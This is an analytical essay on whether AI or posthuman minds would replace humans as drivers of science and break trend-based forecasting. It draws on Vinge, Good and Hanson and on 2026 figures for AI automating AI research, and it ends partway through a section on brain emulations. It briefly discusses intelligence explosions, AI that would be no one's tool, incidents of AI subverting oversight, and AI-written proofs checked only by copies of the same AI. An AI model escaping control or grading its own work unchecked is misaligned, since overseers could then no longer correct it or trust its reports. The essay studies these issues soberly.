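# Would AI or posthuman minds replace humans as the source of scientific progress, and could past human trends still be used to forecast?

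## Where the argument comes from and what it claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human's. Many people who take the idea seriously expect those minds to replace human researchers as the source of important science and invention. They also expect progress to become so fast, or to take such unfamiliar directions, that present methods of forecasting would stop working. The best-known statement of both expectations is a paper that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, prepared for a NASA symposium in March 1993.

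### Vinge's essay

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years humans would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence, and described four ways it could happen. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and cleverer than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they could reasonably be called superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called the time after any of these events the "Post-Human era". Accordingly, a posthuman is a mind, built by humans or descended from them, with abilities well beyond those of any present human. It can be an enhanced person or a machine.

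Three of the four routes depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on that trend. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same dates. Four years of that period remain.

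Vinge described the consequences in only a few lines of his 1993 essay. "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress," he wrote, "that progress will be much more rapid." He based this on a comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests changes in the real world. Humans can simulate those tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such simulations much faster still would be about as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. It could also design minds more intelligent than itself, in even less time. The argument relies on one earlier case, and Vinge acknowledged that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after greater-than-human intelligence emerged.

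Takeoff usually means the period in which machine or enhanced intelligence goes from roughly human level to far above it. People disagree about how long it might last. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no agreed beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He thought a hard takeoff was plausible, even likely, but hoped for a soft one.

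In the 1993 essay, Vinge also made a claim about forecasting, calling the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded". He had been developing the idea for a decade. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints part of a 1983 magazine piece in which he compared the event to the centre of a black hole and complained about its effect on writing science fiction. He wrote that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now had to include a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

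The image of a black hole suggests that nothing at all gets out. Stephen Hawking, quoted by Long Now, an organisation devoted to long-term thinking, wrote that at a singularity both the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future" would break down. Vinge's own explanations of the word are often milder. In his 2005 talk, he also appealed to mathematics, where a function can lose some regularity at a point without anything becoming infinite there. In a written exchange with critics in 1998, he described a place "where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. A forecaster could respond to that kind of failure by looking for a better model. But Vinge never quite gave up the stronger reading. In the 1998 exchange he defended the mild form, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, and then said that his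 intuition still favoured the strong one. In a later talk on long-term planning, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) compared what lies beyond the event to opera as a flatworm might conceive of it, and concluded that a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical.

Vinge's essay extrapolates a trend to find the date after which nobody can extrapolate trends. This is odd but consistent, because human engineers would keep producing the hardware curve until that date. His confidence that progress afterwards would be much faster is harder to reconcile with the strong reading, because it is a forecast about the posthuman period. If that forecast is reasonable, humans can predict at least the rough pace of a posthuman world, whether or not they can predict the details.

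### What von Neumann and Good had already said

The oldest predecessor Vinge found was in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a long obituary of the mathematician by a colleague and friend. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how accelerating technological progress and changes in human life seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on. Vinge said that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but the obituary doesn't establish this. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, without quotation marks, so either man could have introduced the word. The sentence just before it does quote von Neumann, but on a rather different worry, that humanity's interests might change and "the present curiosities in science may cease".

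Judging from Ulam's report, von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress that becomes very fast. Vinge distinguished his own view from this. For him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb. In a 2001 interview, which the dictionary entry *Singularity* also reprints, he said that once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, things would soon be very different, and "since the creative impetus would not be from us", the result would be in some sense unknowable. On this account, the future is hard to know because minds other than ours would be doing the inventing, not because progress would be fast.

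The idea that machines would do the inventing came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who published it twice. The earlier version is less famous but deals more directly with who does science. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined that the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. There would then "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", far faster than any before it. Medicine would advance enormously from one month to the next, and the human researchers "might have to take a back seat". Good guessed that this would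 happen in 1978.

Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. If it did, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women of genius, so even in 1962 the argument did not depend on computers alone. The volume's editor added a note of dissent, arguing that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. In some fields, human scientists might also keep an advantage because they could draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, is now a weak one, but the objection holds up better because it does not depend on how intelligent the machine is.

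*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) argued that humans would design the first ultraintelligent machine, probably with a large artificial neural network in it, but that such machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge later built on this step. In a widely quoted passage, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than humans can, those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within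 the twentieth century.

In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI improving AI, so that years of advances happen in months or less. Good's derivation of it is short and strong because the machine's ability to do AI research follows from his definition of the machine and needs no separate assumption. But the definition does not establish how fast the improvement would be. A machine may be able to design a better successor but take a long time to do it, or each improvement may be harder than the one before. Good also concluded only that humans would not need to invent anything further, which is a weaker claim than that nothing they did would matter any more.

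Vinge credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but faulted him for not pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". Good had added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge answered that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also broadened the cause of the runaway from one kind of machine to superhuman intelligence reached by any route. Finally, he turned Good's passing remark about unguessable principles into a general thesis about the limits of forecasting.

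### Three schools of thought

As the word "singularity" spread, it picked up other meanings. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine from the literature, including the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, and notes that Vinge's essay uses several at once. The most useful classification came earlier, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He distinguished three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

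The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, whose chief advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that people underestimate future change. They expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technology builds on itself, so change accelerates. The school's strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that let us predict "with fair precision" when a given technology will arrive, including artificial intelligence.

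Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate of the Event Horizon view. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will be different in kind from the present and weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as a person would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. On this view, the future after such minds exist is therefore "absolutely unpredictable".

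The third school, the Intelligence Explosion, originated with Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself a member. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, which can raise intelligence, and the smarter minds can then repeat the process in a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a chain reaction in uranium, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would move to the time scale of transistors instead of neurons, and superintelligence would arrive before physical limits stopped further improvement.

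Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. That forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion, because progress will be much faster than the old curve predicts once minds run at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky stopped there, but the strong Event Horizon and the strong Intelligence Explosion also conflict with each other. Someone who holds that the future after superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable cannot consistently predict that it will contain a rapid ascent to the limits of physics.

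Vinge's essay draws on all three ideas. It takes the date of the singularity from a smooth curve, its speed from a feedback loop, and the claim that we would have to discard our models from the Event Horizon. The core versions of these ideas are compatible, but the strongest versions conflict, so a reader has to choose between them. Much of the confusion about whether "the singularity" makes forecasting impossible comes from people who have not chosen.

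### The argument in six premises

It helps, then, to take the argument apart. The first half concerns who does the research.

1. Human minds have made scientific and technological progress so far.
2. Minds that are better at research than humans will exist.
3. Once they exist, the pace and direction of progress no longer depend on humans.

The displacement claim is that human researchers no longer drive scientific and technological progress after a takeoff. The second half of the argument concerns prediction.

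4. Human researchers and institutions produced the trends that forecasters use.
5. Nobody can rely on a trend once something else has replaced its causes.

The argument's forecasting claim is that if humans no longer drive progress after a takeoff, forecasters cannot rely on trends that human researchers and institutions produced.

6. Weaker minds cannot predict stronger ones.

So nothing takes the place of the lost trends, which is the unpredictability claim.

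Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 4, which describe the past. Vinge himself listed reasons why premise 2 might be false. Philosophical arguments against machine minds might be right. Single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed, which would have left the hardware of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In his 2007 talk, Vinge described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which hardware keeps improving for a while but nobody ever learns to write the software. But the argument assumes premise 2, because it is about what would follow if research ability passed the human level, so the dispute is over premises 3, 5 and 6.

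Premise 3 is easy to miss because Vinge's wording assumes it. The clause "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress" takes for granted that the new minds would drive progress, and the rest of the sentence is only about how fast that progress would be. Part of the support for the premise comes from Good's point that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Another part comes from Vinge's argument that nobody would hold the machines back, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Together these points make it likely that people would put better minds to work on research, but they do not show that the work would continue at the same pace and in the same direction whatever humans did. In the 1998 exchange Vinge proposed, as a sign to watch for, that the most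 effective research organisations would no longer suffer from a shortage of scientists and engineers. That would be good evidence that human labour had stopped limiting research, though an organisation can have all the researchers it wants and still have to wait for money or permission that only people can give.

Premise 5 is a general claim about trends rather than about intelligence, and whether it is true depends on what one counts as a cause. Vinge's favourite example is the long improvement of computer hardware, which he pictured in a 2005 talk as a curve lying on top of the shorter curves of individual technologies. The overall trend had outlived the technologies underneath it. Human engineers developed all of those technologies, so anyone who thinks the engineers were the cause that mattered can keep the premise, but someone who thinks the trend reflected demand for computing, or the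 physics of making things smaller, has less reason to.

The forecasting claim could be true even if premise 6 is false. Someone who can no longer use any past trend might still reason from physical limits, economics, or what is known about the new minds' goals. To rule this out, premise 6 has to hold for nearly every question worth asking. This makes Vinge's distinction in the 1993 essay relevant. He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would never produce a human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the world after a singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind, though he granted that it was hard to say precisely what that kind would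 be like.

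## What it means to drive scientific progress

Vinge wrote of a time "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", and premise 3 depends on what "drives" means. People use the word in at least four senses. The drivers of a field may be those who do most of the work, those without whom progress would slow or stop, those who choose the problems and decide when to give one up, or those who judge which results are correct and worth having.

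An ordinary university laboratory splits these roles among different people. Graduate students do most of the work. The professor chooses the problems and may not have run an experiment for ten years. Referees, and later other laboratories, judge the results. The laboratory may depend most on a technician who spends two hours a week keeping an old instrument running, if nobody else knows how and nobody sells a replacement. By convention, most people would credit the professor with driving the research, but that does not help predict what will happen when the technician retires.

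Watching a laboratory for a month could show who does the work, who picks the problems and who judges the results. Necessity is harder to observe because it depends on what would happen in someone's absence, and classifications of AI research tend to leave it out. *AUTORESEARCH AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, grades them from level 0, where humans do everything, to level 4, where AI carries out research from end to end and humans are not needed for its routine progress. The grade depends on who controls the workflow, executes the tasks, has the authority to validate results and bears responsibility for them. The survey places today's integrated systems at level 2, where AI executes substantial parts of the research and humans verify it. But the grade does not show whether a field needs the AI, since humans might have made a level 4 system's discoveries just as soon,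 and a level 1 search tool could be indispensable.

### Automatable and automated

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether AI could do research and whether it does. Research and development is automatable when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. It is automated when AI actually does the work. Cunningham and colleagues note that research could be automatable without being automated, because slow diffusion or regulation could keep humans in research jobs long after machines could do those jobs equally well. Under the cost condition, a system that matched a good research team but used fifty times the team's budget in electricity and chips would not make research automatable.

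A company may also hand a job to AI before AI does it as well as an employee, because the AI is quick and cheap and checking its output takes less time than doing the job. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet Anthropic's models already write most of Anthropic's code. AI companies have automated parts of their research before AI can do all of it.

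Premise 2, that minds better at research than humans will exist, implies roughly that research can be automated, but not that it will be. Vinge supports that further step by remarking that a ban only hands the advantage to somebody else. His argument depends on competition between people, so it could fail even if the machines turned out exactly as he expected.

### Four discoveries from the autumn of 2026

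The clearest case of AI doing scientific work is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in theoretical computer science. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some way of setting $n$ variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, growing at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c$ above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the conjecture.

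*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a fairly exact account of who did what. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. On Hexagon, which hosts the paper, the text is labelled as primarily AI-generated, and the extent of human understanding is listed as "some parts".

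Humans nevertheless chose the problem. Whoever set the models to work on 3-SAT, refuting the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) mattered because theorists had spent 27 years deriving other results from it. The algorithm has no practical use, so only someone who already cared about the questions human complexity theorists ask would have a reason to want it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers every input that fits in the memory of any computer.

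Both people and machines judged whether the proofs were correct. Both companies used Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. Lean can establish that a conclusion follows, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof and found the statement correct, though its bound is weaker than the one in the paper. The weaker bound is still subexponential, which is enough for a refutation. At Anthropic, AI models made the comparison. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company's paper as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof and "other instances of the same models" reviewed it. Three unpaid academics recruited by OpenAI are running a human review, and Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*,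 reported that Impagliazzo and Paturi are also examining OpenAI's result. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Machines now do much of the work of checking correctness, but it was people who judged the result important, mostly before it existed.

Humans had 27 years and did not find the algorithm, which suggests that AI brought the discovery forward, perhaps by a long way. But neither company's model was necessary on its own, because if one had never existed, the other would have refuted the hypothesis in the same month. A test of necessity always gives this odd answer when two parties reach a result independently, even though the result depended on the two together. The test is therefore useful only when applied to a whole class, such as all AI systems or all human researchers, and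 premise 3 is about classes of that kind.

Google DeepMind's number theory result involved a human more closely. On 2 December it posted two papers, one of which proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups. A class group measures how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in a given number system. According to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026), a team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of the Gemini 4 model, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, and a computer checked the main theorems. Guiding the agents also involves choosing, though the choices are smaller than which conjecture to work on. Pagano's involvement doesn't show that he was necessary. Without him, the agents might have failed completely or finished a week later. To find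 out, someone would have to run them with no guide, or with a graduate student in his place.

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026. Humans clearly chose the problem. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859, David Hilbert put it on his list of problems for the new century in 1900, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for it in 2000. It is less clear how much of the work AI did, because "AI-assisted" could describe a proof in which a model supplied a single lemma or one in which it supplied nearly everything. The long record of failure without AI is better evidence of AI's role, because it bears on whether AI was needed. But it isn't conclusive, because mathematical knowledge accumulates and an unaided proof might have been ten years away, or a hundred.

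The fourth case comes from biology, and people disagree about almost every part of it. In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported Anthropic's reply that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts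 and that its biology team cannot see them.

The argument about credit mixes two of the senses of driving, choosing and being necessary. If Mestre is right about the guidance, humans did more of the choosing than "Claude-led" implies. If the Copenhagen team already had the finding, biologists would have learned of the system when the team published, so Claude was not necessary, however little guidance it received. The judging had hardly begun, because in early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding out takes laboratory experiments that no database search can replace. This fits the pattern that *AUTORESEARCH AI* describes, in which AI can take over more of the research where results are machine-readable and quick to check, and less where they depend on physical experiments. That pattern may explain why the other three discoveries are theorems.

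### How much of AI research AI does

Individual discoveries are poor evidence of how much research AI does overall. The most detailed figures come from inside AI companies, which have both the models and a strong motive to use them, and Anthropic has published more than most. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By September it was over 90%, according to a securities filing described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). Each engineer also contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

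Writing code is only one part of research, so Anthropic also tried to estimate how much of its research as a whole its models lead. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, put the figure at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Chan and colleagues, citing the same post, give the starting figure as 1% in March. Either way, nearly all of the rise happened within half a year. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the proportion of research and development that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision, so "led" does not mean that AI decided what the company should work on.

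Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%. Using models makes it practical to grade more work than any human panel could read, but it means AI judged how much AI had contributed. A generous rater would inflate the figure, and one whose standards shifted during the year could also distort the trend, which is more interesting. Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from outside organisations to monitor such metrics, and their ratings of even a small sample of the same work would be a useful check.

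Even in the plainest sense of driving progress, AI's share depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. AI does 90% of the work measured in lines of code, but only 26% measured in pieces of research that someone has to carry from start to finish.

### Why a share of the work is not a share of the influence

If two people carry a piano upstairs and neither could lift it alone, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the result is due to each. The whole result depends on each of them, so their influence, unlike their shares of the work, need not add up to 100%.

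AI's share of the work is also a misleading measure because people do more of whatever becomes easier. One guess, from a post on the Redwood Research blog, is that even when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers' productivity rises by much less than ten times, and probably by less than two, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. An engineer who used to write one script to test an idea may now ask AI for nine more that plot the results in different colours. AI's share of the code then rises from zero to 90% with no additional scientific progress.

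Bottlenecks matter at least as much. Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, applied this point to Anthropic's figures, though others at METR disagree with the conclusions. Suppose that researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and that each finding needs a fixed amount of both. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as many findings. On those assumptions, a 45-fold increase in code could at most double the number of findings, and most of the extra code would have to be of the kind Redwood Research described. The assumption of fixed proportions is probably too strict, because researchers can sometimes use extra code in place of thought, for example by trying twenty variants instead of working out which is best.

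Elasticity comes much closer to measuring influence than AI's share of tasks does. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks in each of two laboratories. In the first, AI can cover for any human who leaves, with a slight loss of quality. In the second, a person must approve every experiment before it starts and every result before it is released, and the staff are already fully occupied. If nine-tenths of the staff left, the first laboratory would lose very little output, while the second would lose nine-tenths of it. The elasticity of output with respect to human labour is therefore close to zero in the first and close to one in the second, even though AI's share of tasks is the same.

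Real AI companies still seem to resemble the second laboratory more than the first. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This is an informed judgement that nobody has tested, but it fits The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which reported that human review had become the constraint.

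There is better evidence on the opposite question of how much slower research would go without the AI. Staff estimates are the weakest part of that evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, described by gentic.news, the median respondent put their output with the company's best model at about four times the usual. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already objected to the small sample and framing of a similar staff survey, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic itself seems not to have taken the fourfold figure as a measure of its overall pace. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

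A more thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal performance data, staffing and computing records, surveys and about fifteen interviews. Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), says that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals, that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of it. Taken at face value, those numbers mean that Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The assistance would therefore multiply its speed by about 1.7, a figure that could not be calculated from the 90% or the 26%.

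The estimate is rough. The acceleration could be between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the reasoning. Still, it estimates the right kind of quantity, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's safety policy uses a similar test. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires a doubled pace that is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, not to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

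None of this shows that humans have become less necessary. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". If AI makes every researcher 1.7 times as fast, losing one reduces output by more than it would without AI.

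### What else could be measured

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking this process. It argues that benchmarks show what AI can do in a test but very little about what it does in a company or what effect that has. It recommends using the metrics together, since each has weaknesses that others can make up for. The table groups the main ones by the question each would help answer.

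| Question | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Evaluations on AI research tasks; randomised trials comparing humans and AI |
| Who does the work? | How researchers spend their time; number of researchers; how companies divide their computing power; capital's share of research spending |
| Who makes the important choices? | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions; lists of what AI systems have permission to do |
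| Who judges the output, and how well? | Retrospective studies of how effective oversight was; incidents in which AI subverts the process |
| How much difference does AI make? | Staff surveys of productivity |

The last row has few entries, and it contains the method that METR trusts least. Some of the other metrics would help when combined with a measure of progress. If a company's research staff shrank by half over two years and its models kept improving at the same rate, that would be strong evidence that human labour had stopped mattering much to the pace, unless the company had also bought much more computing power. The division of spending between people and computing also gives some indication of the elasticities, because a company that wants the most research for its money will tend to spend more on the inputs that its results respond to most. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies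 for this breakdown, along with the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

### The sense that premise 3 needs

Premise 3 is that once better minds exist, the pace and direction of progress no longer depend on humans. It is about whether progress needs humans at all, not whether they do most of the work. Even if AI wrote every line of code and every proof, the premise would be false if the work had to wait each week for a person to approve the next step.

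Choosing and judging bear on the premise only through their effects. The direction of science depends on humans if they pick problems that machines left to themselves would not have picked. A committee that endorses whatever the machines suggest formally chooses the problems, but it has no effect on the science. The test is whether a different human decision would have led to different science. For the discoveries of 2026, it surely would have. If theorists had never become interested in 3-SAT, a model might still have found the algorithm by chance, but neither company would have had much reason to announce it.

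The pace and direction of scientific progress can also depend on different things. Anthropic's June 2026 essay on AI that builds AI, as summarised by gentic.news, includes one future in which firms of a hundred people do the work of ten thousand or more while humans still set the direction, and another in which AI builds its own successors at a pace that depends on the supply of computing power. In the first future, human labour limits the pace much less than it used to, but humans still choose where the effort goes, so premise 3 is at most half true. Dependence comes in degrees, and no one could ever establish a complete absence of human influence, so "no longer depend" is best read as an elasticity close to zero.

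The displacement claim is narrower than premise 3, which supports it, because it is only about human researchers. Legislators, investors and power station owners do no research, but any of them might still be able to speed it up, slow it down or forbid part of it. In that case humans would still be driving progress after human researchers had stopped, so the displacement claim would be true and premise 3 false. A forecaster would then have much less use for the productivity of scientists, but would still need to know what governments and investors were likely to do.

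## Enhanced humans, brain emulations and human-machine teams

Whether human researchers would be displaced depends partly on who counts as human. Three of the four routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed in 1993 involve people. If enhanced people made every important discovery of the next century, one could describe the same facts as humans still driving science or as posthumans having taken over.

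Whether past trends can still be used to forecast scientific progress depends more on which of their causes are still at work than on whether the researchers count as human. A new kind of researcher may preserve only some of those causes.

### Amplified people and teams

Vinge called the route to superhuman minds through enhancing people "intelligence amplification". He included any improvement in people's ability to get information or pass it on, since this was in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. In 1993, he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He expected amplification to be much easier than pure AI because engineers can build on a human mind without first working out what one is. The record since then is mixed. AI found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm on its own, but the speed-up that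 METR measured at Anthropic is mostly amplification in Vinge's sense.

Vinge also proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, to learn how a person could use a strong program to play better than the program does alone. Such teams are a good test of whether machines have displaced humans. As long as the team beats the same program playing alone, the human is contributing. Once the program does as well by itself, the human no longer contributes, even if the team keeps improving.

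Amplifying human abilities need not upset existing trends, because past scientific output already reflects steadily better instruments, libraries and computers. Extending these trends assumes that tools will keep improving at roughly the same rate, and the forecast fails only if they start to improve much faster or much more slowly.

An enhanced person might not experience any break. In *Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, a message that the economist Robin Hanson passed on to an online discussion, Vinge (1998) agreed that someone who becomes greater than human would "regard the singularity more properly as a horizon". A horizon moves back as a traveller approaches, so an enhanced forecaster could always see some way ahead, and the limit on forecasting would depend on who is forecasting.

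Vinge still kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. He also thought "horizon" implied that the same person would be there before and after, which he doubted. When a four-cell embryo becomes a child, "merely enhanced" seems a poor description of what happened to the embryo.

In the displacement claim, it is more useful to reserve "human" for biological people without major enhancement. The embryo example illustrates the problem with a broader definition. If continuity with an earlier human were enough to make a researcher human, enhanced people could never displace human researchers, however strange they became. The boundary of "major enhancement" is vague, but a rebuilt brain clearly counts and a workstation clearly doesn't. The claim is then about whether unenhanced scientists' own work still makes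 a difference, which they would want to know.

### How an emulation economy works

A brain emulation is a working software copy of a particular human brain. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) described how people might make one. Scientists would learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, respond to the signals they receive. They would then record every unit and connection in one person's brain and run the resulting model on a computer. They wouldn't need to understand how the whole brain thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how the software works.

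Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that in March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed what it described as an emulated fruit fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, controlling a simulated body. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* objected to people calling the demonstration an upload. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, mapping them is not yet possible. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumed that emulations would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability, and that order now looks wrong. The case is still worth studying because an emulation would combine a human mind with the speed, cost and numbers of software, separating things that usually change together.

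Brain emulations would affect the economy mainly because they could be copied. Hanson's 1994 example is an emulated contract lawyer who receives an offer to fund a copy of her. She accepts if the copy could earn enough to pay for its hardware and have a life she considers worth living. If she keeps accepting such offers, wages eventually fall to her minimum. A few such lawyers are enough to lower pay across the profession, and many of the others lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has risen. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. A laboratory that relied on one emulated technician to keep an old instrument running could make ten copies of her within hours, so she would no longer be a bottleneck.

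Speed matters less than one might expect, because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range. *The Age of Em* makes this estimate, and lists the idea that fast minds would greatly increase economic growth among its "growth myths". The same money buys one emulation at a thousand times human speed or a thousand at ordinary speed. Research is a partial exception, because in some lines of thought each step depends on the one before. A thousand colleagues cannot divide such work among themselves, but one fast mind could do thirty years of it in eleven days. It would still have to wait for experiments, and an overnight bacterial culture would feel like most of a year.

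Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put the economics into a simple model:

$$Y = A\,(H+U)^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}$$

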